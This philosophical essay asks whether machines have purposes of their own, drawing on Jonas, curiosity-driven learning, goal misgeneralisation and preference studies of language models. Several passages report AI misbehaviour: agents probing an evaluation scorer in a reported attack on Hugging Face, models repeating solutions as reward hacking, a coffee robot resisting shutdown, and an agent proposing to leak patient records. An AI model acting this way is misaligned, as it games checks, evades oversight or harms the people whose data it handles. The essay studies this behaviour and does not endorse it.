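Even in the case of the bacterium, the argument has a logical gap. The bacterium will stop existing without sugar, but it doesn't follow that sugar matters *to* it. Jonas filled the gap by appealing to our own experience. "Life can only be known by life", he wrote. We know from the inside what it is like to need something and try to get it, and he thought this lets us recognise the same thing in other organisms.

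In 2016, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected that this is anthropomorphism, since it reads human experience into creatures that may have nothing like it. In a conference paper on this approach to value, Barrett asks whether Weber and Varela have restored real purpose to biology or only found a more sophisticated way of explaining why organisms seem to have it.

Sigurd Hverven and Thomas Netland defended Jonas in 2021 against the charge that he projected purpose onto living things. As they read him, we encounter living things as purposeful from the start, rather than adding purpose to neutral matter, and seeing them as mere chemistry takes an effort of abstraction. Jonas had argued that a purely mathematical mind would see particles streaming through a region of space but miss the organism.

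The reply has some force, because everybody relies on something like it with other people. Nobody calls it projection when we believe a friend is hungry. But such encounters can mislead us. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. Barandiaran and Almendros think that ChatGPT users encounter a "phantom" in much the same way, because they experience a real conversation with no agent on the other side.

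A defender of Jonas therefore has to explain why the bacterium's purpose is genuine and the triangles' is not. The natural answer is that bacteria have a metabolism, but this assumes that metabolism brings purpose with it, which is what the encounter was supposed to show. Our own experience is good evidence about a friend but much weaker evidence about a bacterium, and it is an especially poor guide to a machine that talks as we do but has no body like ours.

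### A machine that keeps itself going

If purpose comes from having to keep oneself going, engineers could try to build a machine that has to keep itself going. In the comments under the Conscious Entities post, one reader argued that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, already has something exactly like hunger, because it looks for its charger when its battery is low. Another answered that a Roomba is just a clever arrangement of switches, like a thermostat. Jonas's account suggests a more precise difference. A Roomba with a flat battery will work again if someone charges it a year later, but feeding a bacterium that has starved to death won't revive it.

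Jaeger makes a similar point about software, which people can store, erase and reload without affecting how it performs. But this depends on how they treat it. Suppose a program rents its computers and earns the rent by checking proofs, and the owner will permanently delete the only copy if it can't pay. The program notices when its balance is falling and looks for more work. It now has an existence to lose and regulates itself to keep it, as Di Paolo's adaptive bacterium does. (Researchers have built simpler machines with simulated needs.)

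The program still doesn't make its own parts, so it fails the individuality condition, but it is hard to say why that should be decisive. The argument began with the idea that things matter to a being that can perish, and the program can perish. A defender could say that the threat to the program comes from its owner, whereas a bacterium is fragile by nature. But if the owner died and an automatic system went on collecting the rent, the program would be in the same position.

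Jaeger also considers whether a machine could be autopoietic, or self-producing. Computer scientists have simulated such systems for decades, but he argues that a simulation can't capture everything a living system does. A truly autopoietic machine would have to make its own hardware to suit its own goals. This would require a new kind of computer, with no strict division between hardware and software, and materials far more adaptable than engineers have now. He expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

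This reply means accepting that an artefact could have goals of its own. A living cell that biologists assembled from simple chemicals would have them by Jaeger's standards. His argument is therefore about algorithms on ordinary computers and doesn't cover everything that people could make.

People's purposes also probably don't depend on their being able to die. If doctors made the student immortal, she would have less reason to eat, but a gap in a proof would still upset her. Jonas could answer that mortality explains how things first came to matter, and that they can still matter to a being no longer at risk. This is reasonable, but it means that a machine's having nothing to lose doesn't prove that nothing matters to it.

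## Experiments with machines built to be curious or to set their own goals

Researchers have tried for more than thirty years to give machines motives that don't come from an outside task. They have written programs that seek out what they can't yet predict, keep simulated needs satisfied, or choose their own goals. Most of these programs are intrinsically motivated in the machine-learning sense, meaning that they compute their own rewards.

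These machines are relevant to the claim that human needs determine all of a machine's goals, because they do things nobody asked them to do.

### Curiosity as prediction error

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes his 1990 design for a program that predicts what its sensors will register next and receives a reward proportional to its error. A large error usually means the situation is unfamiliar, so the program goes where it has something to learn. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the program moves on to other situations.

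Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, applied the idea to video games. A program that tries to predict every pixel can spend forever watching leaves move in a breeze, because their motion is hard to predict and makes no difference to anything the program does. To avoid this, the researchers trained one network to look at two successive views of the game and work out which action the program had taken between them. This network has no reason to keep track of leaves. It turns each view into a list of numbers, called features, and a second network predicts the features of the next view. The reward is

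r = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η sets the scale and the double bars mean the distance between the two lists. If η is 1, the prediction is (2, 5) and the actual features are (3, 7), the reward is ½ × (1² + 2²) = 2.5.

With this as its only reward, the program learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. It also learned to kill and dodge enemies, although the game didn't reward it for this. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying kept it in parts of the level it already knew, where little reward was left. It never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

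When the researchers trained the same program further on the third level, it got worse. It reached a point it couldn't pass, everything before that point became familiar, and the reward fell almost to zero. They call this "vaguely analogous to boredom". The analogy is loose, because a bored person usually looks for something else to do, while this program gradually lost its skills.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested programs driven only by curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it never received the score during training. When curious programs controlled both paddles in *Pong*, rallies that served no human need went on for so long that the game's software broke down.

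But in a few games the curious program did worse than random play. The researchers suspect that curiosity often works because game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, some of the program's apparent direction came from the people who designed the games decades earlier.

### What curiosity adds to achievement

Programs that learn only from the score do badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler kind of curiosity. One network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict that list, and the program's reward is the size of the prediction error. The second network predicts well only for screens like those it has seen before, so a large error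 indicates a new place.

A program with this reward alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. When the game score was added to the reward, the program averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human and 2,497 for the same learning method without curiosity.

Programmers can remove a program's curiosity and leave the rest of it unchanged, which psychologists can't do with a person, so this comparison is cleaner than any in the studies of people. In a maze with nine rooms and a reward only in the last, the large-scale study found that a program without curiosity never reached the goal in any trial, while one with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. An intrinsic motive can therefore cause achievement, at least in a machine and where outside rewards are rare. It isn't always needed, though, since adding curiosity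 made almost no difference on the Atari game *Solaris*.

Curiosity also didn't give these programs anything like a lasting aim. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six locked doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the doors at the end by leaving some nearer doors shut. The curious program usually used its keys on the nearer doors. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time. A sense of purpose, as psychologists measure it, is mostly about such long-term plans.

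### Static on a television

A well-known flaw in rewarding a program for its prediction errors is that the program could watch the static on an untuned television forever, because static is unpredictable.

For the large-scale study, the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the program a button that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs still learned to reach the goal with enough training. The same flaw appeared unintentionally in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the researchers had set to repeat the player's last move at random. A program rewarded for failing to predict the next screen averaged 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because, at the boundary, it could never predict which room it would be in next.

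Schmidhuber's remedy, from 1991, was to reward a program for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Suppose a program's error on static is 10 at every visit, while its error on a puzzle falls from 10 to 6, then to 3, and stays there. If the reward equals the error, static gives 10 every time, which is soon more than the puzzle gives. If the reward equals the drop in error since the last visit, the puzzle gives 4, then 3, then nothing, while static never gives any reward. The program therefore works on the puzzle while it is learning and leaves when it stops improving.

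He later extended this to a theory of what people find interesting. When we find a pattern in something, we can describe it more briefly, as Newton's law of gravity gives a short description of many falling objects. If B is how simple some data seems to an observer, then its interest is the rate at which B is rising:

I ∝ dB/dt.

On this theory, a dark room and a screen of static are both boring, because the room is already simple and the static never becomes simpler. Schmidhuber thought the same drive motivates infants, artists and pure mathematicians. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as his own grin in the mirror as he learned to juggle, but he also proposed experiments to test whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions are improving fastest.

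In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007), a robot used learning progress to decide what to do. It compared its recent errors with its earlier ones in each kind of situation and favoured the kind in which its errors were falling fastest. It avoided situations in which it could learn nothing, and it moved from easy ones to harder ones without being programmed to follow that order.

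Like the robot, the mathematics student moves from easier problems to harder ones, but besides being curious, she cares about number theory in particular. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean. By that definition, number theory and the layout of a maze are interchangeable as long as both yield progress. The student wouldn't accept a maze instead, and she would probably put up with a year of no progress to keep studying number theory.

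### Simulated needs

Someone who is hungry wants food until they have had enough. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined this feature of bodily needs with the mathematics of reward. In the simplest version of their theory, an animal has an ideal level of something, called a set point, and earns a reward equal to the fall in its distance from that point:

reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|.

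Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20. At level 60, the meal moves the animal from 40 units below the set point to 20 below, so the reward is +20. At level 95, it moves the animal from 5 units below to 15 above, so the reward is −10. Whether the same meal is good or bad therefore depends on the animal's energy level, and no separate rule about overeating is needed.

The formula also prevents a machine from collecting unlimited points by eating all day, as it could if each meal earned a fixed 20 points. If it deliberately runs its energy down from 100 to 60 so that it can refill, it loses 40 points on the way down and gains 40 on the way back, for a total of zero. If later rewards count for less, as they usually do in this kind of learning, it loses points overall.

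Keramati and Gutkin mainly wanted to explain animal behavior, but engineers use similar ideas in machines. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey of robots that learn from interacting with people, researchers in that field have given much more attention to designs in which a robot keeps its internal needs met than to curiosity.

A critic can object that such a need is only a number. If a programmer changed the set point from 100 to 0, the machine would avoid food as reliably as it had looked for it, and reaching 0 would not harm it unless the programmer had arranged that too. An animal, by contrast, dies without food whatever level its brain treats as ideal.

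In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a kind of robot that would meet part of this objection. It would be made of soft, sensor-filled materials that could tear or wear out, and it would regulate the conditions it needs to keep working. The right set point would then depend on the robot's body, and a robot with the wrong one would break down. Man and Damasio hoped such a machine might come to have something like feelings. But this was only a proposal, so it doesn't show that vulnerability produces feeling. The argument from metabolism would also still apply, because the robot wouldn't make its own parts.

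### Agents that choose their own goals

A curious program follows one rule and has no particular goal. Other researchers have built agents that set themselves a goal, such as putting a block in a box, and then practise until they can reach it. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines them as agents that generate both their own goals and their own learning signals. An agent that learns to reach goals supplied from outside does not qualify, however many it can reach.

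An agent that sets its own goals needs ways to represent possible goals, measure whether it has reached one, and choose what to try next. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, discuss such agents in text worlds with no external rewards. By choosing its goals well, an agent can make its own curriculum, starting with easy goals and working up until it has mastered everything it can.

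Learning progress is a popular basis for choosing goals. Suppose an agent's success rate has recently risen from 20% to 50% on one goal, from 98% to 99% on another, and stayed at zero on a third. It will choose the first, because the second is almost mastered and the third may be impossible.

Language models let agents express far more goals by putting them into words. In 2023, a team led by Guanzhi Wang built Voyager, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*. The model proposed its own next task, wrote a program to carry it out, and saved the programs that worked. The researchers didn't tell it to craft any particular tool, but they told it in the prompt that its ultimate goal was to discover as many diverse things as possible, so the goals it proposed were means to that end.

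In 2017, Pathak and colleagues thought there was still no practical way to measure learning progress in complex settings. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a method for agents built on language models to predict how much progress they would make on each of many goals, including goals they have never tried, and to use the predictions to choose among them. In the Little-Zoo test environment, an agent using this method mastered every goal. Earlier methods failed there unless experts gave them a lot of extra information.

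This agent chose the order in which it learned, but the researchers had made the goals available and written the rule it used to choose among them. The result is better evidence that machines can choose well among goals than that they can come up with new ones.

### What language models choose when nobody sets the goal

A language model might also choose goals without any such rule, perhaps because it has picked up from human writing a sense of what is worth doing. Several research systems already rely on this when they prompt a model to suggest interesting problems.

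*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people. In a game about alchemy, players could brew any of six potions. On each turn they picked a potion, chose two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether they had the recipe right. They had 144 turns, with no instruction about which potions to make. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. Nobody offered the people extra money or course credit for learning the recipes.

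People got the recipe right on 40% of their turns during the game and 64% in the test on the original six. They usually worked on one potion for a while, moved on to others, and later went back through the recipes as if rehearsing them. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test. The models tended to find an easy recipe and then make the same potion over and over.

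Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It moved among the potions and scored almost perfectly on the original six in the test. But its 50 runs were much more alike than 50 people would have been, and no model's behaviour closely matched any individual person's. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act like the students in the original experiment, made little overall difference.

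Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition "reward hacking", meaning that the models reused a known solution to keep getting positive feedback, even though nobody had told them that successes counted. A likely reason is that developers train these models to complete tasks successfully. In this respect, GPT-5 was more like the mathematics student at fifteen, who worked for marks, than the student now.

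The result is limited evidence about machines in general. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and newer models have since replaced most of the five tested. The team reached the same overall conclusion when they let the later GPT-5.4 play the same on-screen game as the people, but Gemini's results suggest that the difference between people and models isn't fixed. Playing an alchemy game is also very different from deciding how to spend one's evenings, and some of the 175 people may have guessed that a test was coming.

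### Rewards that a search discovered

In all of these machines, a person decided what would be rewarding or wrote the instructions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues removed part of that decision in their 2010 paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by looking for the reward functions that evolution would favour.

They kept two things separate that people easily confuse. Fitness, F, measures how well an agent's whole life went by an evolutionary standard, such as how often it ate. The reward function, r, is what the agent learns from while it is alive. For each candidate r, a computer runs many simulated lives in different environments and averages the fitness. The best reward function is

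r* = the r with the highest average F.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto showed why the best reward function for an agent may not be one that rewards only meals, even when fitness is measured by meals. Their simulated agent lived on a small grid with two boxes. In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained no food until halfway through the agent's life, so an agent that learned only from meals had nothing to learn from before then. The search favoured reward functions that also rewarded opening boxes. An agent with one of these spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and was already good at it when the food appeared.

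The researchers chose the measure of fitness, the environments and the range of reward functions to search, but they neither told the agent to play with boxes nor wrote a reward for doing so.

Barto, Singh and Lewis's *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, with no sharp line between them. A reward's place on it depends on how directly the behaviour it encourages contributes to evolutionary success. Eating contributes almost immediately, while opening empty boxes may contribute much later or never. This conclusion is about where rewards come from and doesn't rule out a difference in how people experience eating and playing.

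### Whose end a curious machine pursues

A defender of the contention can accept all of these results. The Mario program dodged enemies without being told to, but only because its designers had made new sights rewarding. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, a paper on rewards for robots, describes intrinsic motivation in machines as "an engineered reward". Schmidhuber himself argued for building curiosity into machines because it helps them solve problems that come from outside. On this reading, curiosity is a means to the engineer's ends, and the machine's purpose is still derived, though less directly than a thermostat's.

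A critic can reply that human curiosity has a similar history, as Dennett argued about human ends in general. According to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study of human adults, intrinsic motivation may have evolved because it leads to knowledge and skills that later help with survival and reproduction. If the student's curiosity is her own even though it arose because it was useful for something else, then usefulness to an engineer doesn't show that a machine's curiosity isn't its own.

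The defender can still reply that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no purposes to pass on. Singh and colleagues' search reduces this difference, since the researchers didn't intend the reward for opening boxes. It doesn't remove the difference, because they did intend to find reward functions that score well on a measure they had chosen.

It is also unclear what in the machine corresponds to human curiosity. The reward adjusts the program during training, and the trained program can run without it, so the reward isn't much like the pleasure of discovery. Pathak and colleagues tried their Mario program on the third level with no further training, and therefore no reward, and it got a little under half as far as it had on the first. It kept exploring because training had left it with that habit. In this respect the reward is more like evolutionary fitness, which shaped what people want without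 being what they want. This comparison helps the critic, because it makes exploring, rather than the reward, the closest thing the program has to a final end. But it also implies that nothing in the trained program corresponds to enjoying a discovery.

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, tried to add another ability these machines lack, that of recognising their own goals. Their program starts without knowing that it has any. It observes its actions and their effects, and infers a goal that would explain its behaviour. It can then explain an earlier action by how it contributed to that goal. Botelho and colleagues say that events now have a "cold" meaning for the program, by which they mean that it registers the events' importance to its goals without any feeling.

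They argue that a program can't be ruled out just because it only follows rules, since a bacterium does too. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks bacteria have purposes. But a thermostat with a suitable program attached could observe itself and infer that its goal was 20 degrees, without the temperature becoming any more important to it.

These experiments bear mainly on two of the four things that might make a goal one's own: who set it, and whether the machine pursues it for its own sake. People chose the rule, or at least the standard for choosing it, but often neither chose nor foresaw the particular goals. Once trained, a curious program explores for the sake of exploring, but only in the thin sense in which a theorem prover seeks a proof for its own sake. None of the programs considers whether its curiosity is worth having, and the experiments don't test whether failure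 matters to the programs.

Researchers could at least test whether a machine cares about a goal in Frankfurt's sense. They could let an agent work for a long time on a goal it had chosen, then stop rewarding progress on it and offer easier progress elsewhere. An agent that follows only learning progress should switch. If the agent instead kept returning to the old goal and protected the time it spent there, it would be behaving much more like the student.

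## Observed goals of trained language models

Companies train language models to be useful, so any other goal that a model picks up is a by-product. If models do have such goals, then a machine can have ends that nobody wanted, and in that sense human needs do not set all of its ends. It wouldn't follow that these goals are the model's own, just as a typing error that nobody intended is not the typewriter's purpose.

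### A program that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of an unintended goal. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

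This is goal misgeneralisation, the problem that the theorem prover with a taste for easy conjectures illustrated earlier. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a program takes. Either it is pursuing some goal, or it is a device that follows a rule without aiming at anything. The program has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and, on average,

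p(τ if it has a goal) > p(τ if it is a device).

A program that jumps over lava on its way to the wrong place can meet this condition, but one that gets stuck in a corner probably doesn't.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.1% of test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. In one level, the trained program kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

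Slightly different training would have produced a different goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a program that learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level.

Nobody wanted the program to run past the coin, so human needs did not set this goal. But it is hard to say exactly what the goal was. The program might have been heading for the wall instead of simply running right, though further tests favoured running right. The part of the program that chose its moves and the part that estimated future reward had also learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it isn't clear which part the goal would belong to.

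In another game, the program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Collecting keys had gone from a means to something like a final end, as mathematics did for the student. But she knew what she had originally wanted from mathematics and could compare the two, while the program's training had never distinguished the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests.

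### Ends that follow from other ends

A machine can also acquire goals nobody asked for when its training has gone exactly to plan. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, imagine a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It has to get the beans, work the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. Staying switched on and having money or computing power help with almost any goal, so researchers expect machines with very different final goals to share many instrumental ones.

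Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that lets researchers test for such ends. An agent intends an outcome if it would be just as satisfied with a different action guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could get the money anyway. But he would still burn the garage if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

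The same method could show whether the robot values its own survival. If the robot lets people switch it off once somebody guarantees that the coffee will arrive anyway, it valued staying on only as a means of getting the coffee delivered. The test uses behaviour, so nobody has to decide first whether the robot has beliefs or desires. But it is reliable only for agents that consistently choose the best action available, and language models often don't.

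Fourie explains these ends, like a theorem prover's lemmas, with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If training rewards long-term planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. In Fourie's view, such goals follow from an end that people imposed from outside. He considers them features rather than removable faults, and thinks people have to manage them, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans.

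This is convincing for the coffee robot. Nobody intended it to guard its switch, but it does so to fetch coffee that a person wanted, so the goal of guarding it is still derived.

The reading fits CoinRun less well, because running right did not help achieve anything the designers wanted in the test levels. Fourie accepts that some goals arise by accident, and compares them to Aristotle's example of a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who repays a debt. But if people "imposed" the goal of running right, they did so only in the sense that their actions caused it, and in that sense the student's parents also imposed her love of mathematics.

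AI agents repeatedly acted beyond their assigned scope in 2026. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the July attack on Hugging Face seemed primarily motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. The agents may have been interested in the scorer as a means of scoring well, or out of a habit left over from training, where a scorer decides the reward. In either case, nobody intended this interest, and it gives little reason to think the agents valued knowledge of the scorer for its own sake.

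### What models say they prefer

To find out whether language models have broader goals, researchers often ask them to choose between possible states of the world. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 states, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter.

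Random answers would often be circular. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, for example, has no overall ranking. Three options give three comparisons and 2³ = 8 possible patterns of answers, two of which are circular, so a model that answered at random would give a circular pattern 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then gave each outcome an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

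Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores one point more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Some of the rankings were almost certainly unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is good evidence of a pattern in the model's choices, but a ranking is not yet a goal. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The rankings therefore extend beyond multiple choice, although naming a painting does not show that a model would try to save it.

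The rankings also depend on the setting. In an experiment in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models said which of two countries they preferred while writing, for example, a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Switching the setting changed their preferences far more than rewording the question did, although the researchers tested rewording on only one model. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones.

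People also write differently for Reddit and for school, but we usually have other evidence of what a person thinks, such as how they vote or where they go on holiday. For a language model, it isn't clear that any one setting shows what it "really" prefers.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off involving choices that might matter to an AI system if anything does, such as whether to accept deletion, shutdown or less computing power. The tests varied how much was at stake. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model can therefore rank hundreds of outcomes consistently and still respond erratically, or not at all, when the stakes for itself rise.

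### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's stated preferences are unreliable evidence of its goals when it faces no consequences for its answers. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include tests of which tasks Claude chooses. The card for Claude 4 reported that the model consistently avoided harmful tasks. Since Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm, this is weak evidence that the preference is Claude's own. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests in the cards cover only the Claude family and five qualities of a task, including difficulty, urgency and helpfulness.

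Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers and made each model start on the task it had chosen. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When the amount of writing was the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

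In another experiment, the researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then made up questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to real questions from the website Quora. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kind of question was typically more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. At 600 points, the model would choose its favourite with probability

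1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 0.97.

Models also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because the aims of training don't easily explain them. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, for example, so they presumably didn't want models to avoid it. Such preferences are some of the best evidence that trained models have inclinations nobody intended.

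The leisure result is harder to interpret. A model that tends to write a certain kind of text will probably also choose a prompt that asks for it, so the experiment may have measured one tendency twice. Models also prefer well-written questions, and the leisure questions came from an AI system while the others came from Quora users. The first objection would also apply to the student, who does number theory in her evenings and would choose it from a list. But she gives up other things for it, and it isn't clear that a model gives up anything by alphabetising 160 words instead of 80.

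### Whether preferences make models work harder

Workers who thought they were helping cancer researchers labelled more images than workers who were given no reason for the task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a similar idea on seven language models. They worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of the choices the researchers had held back.

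The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model in the prompt that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the quality of the work could change at all.

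| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Comparisons won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is an outcome the model ranks high | The prize is an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| The prize is a harmful outcome | No prize | 40.5% |

The 51.2% for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when told to, but not when the reward was an outcome they had said they preferred. This is a serious problem for treating their preference rankings as goals.

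However, models did worse work when the prizes were harmful, so some consequences do affect their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which suggests that training can make an outcome affect behaviour when a ranking alone doesn't. The prizes were also imaginary, and a conscientious human translator might do equally good work whichever charity benefited.

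Models' stated preferences also differ from their behaviour in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models seemed more concerned about others and the environment when asked about their preferences than when they played. Their moves favoured their own payoffs more than their answers had suggested. The paper adds that two agents with the same priorities can behave differently because one plans better or chooses more consistently, so behaviour isn't a perfect guide to preferences either.

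A different approach is to give a model a goal and see how fully it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, its abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm its abilities would allow above the random average. The researchers estimated what a model is capable of by testing it separately on each part of the job, such as finding a block's height from unreliable measurements.

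Most of the eight models did less than they could. All of them measured each block fewer times when they had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones can work on a single problem for days, as Astra did on Erdős's conjectures. The study also covers only goals in the prompt, so even a perfect score would show only that a model fully pursues a goal someone else gave it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model might cut corners because its training also rewarded short answers or quick results, so a low score could mean that it has other goals rather than none.

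*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily behaviour can suggest a goal that may not exist. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's smaller models, navigate to a square on a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It may have wanted the key, but it had presumably also learned from many stories and games that keys are worth picking up.

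The researchers also looked inside the model and reconstructed a rough map that included the model's position and the target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than behaviour alone, because it connects the behaviour to something in the model that represents the target. But it doesn't show whose goal it was, and here the researchers had chosen the target.

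### Imitation, side effects of training and role-play

Many of these results could come from imitation. People often write that paperwork is dull, so a model trained on their writing might well choose shorter lists to alphabetise. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of larger models resembled one another more closely, and suspected this was because the models had learned from much of the same text. Imitation could also explain why rankings didn't improve the models' work, since a model might learn what people say they value without acquiring the motivation that usually goes with it.

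A goal can begin as imitation and still become one's own, as when a student copies her teachers' standards for years before holding herself to them. Imitation is a good reason to distrust what a model says about its preferences, but a weaker reason to dismiss a preference that consistently affects what it does.

Behaviour that departs from what the developers wanted but resembles what they rewarded is better explained as a side effect of training. If human raters mark down unwelcome answers, a model may learn to avoid the questions that call for them. A model could acquire an unintended goal this way, as the CoinRun program did. The goal could still be the model's own, since evolution produced many human goals in a similar way.

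Role-play makes goals harder to attribute to a model, because they might belong to a character. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, put 21 agents in ordinary situations with no malicious instructions and found harmful choices across many models. In one example, an assistant in an overcrowded hospital proposes to send patient records to an outside service to summarise them faster. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment "intrinsic" because it comes from the agent's own decisions, not from a malicious user or broken software. But the proposed leak was a means of producing summaries the hospital wanted, so it isn't an intrinsic purpose in the sense that matters here.

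How often the agent made the harmful choices depended heavily on the persona the prompt gave it and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real. This fits the idea that a model works out what a certain character would do and does it, in which case the character's goals need not be the model's own.

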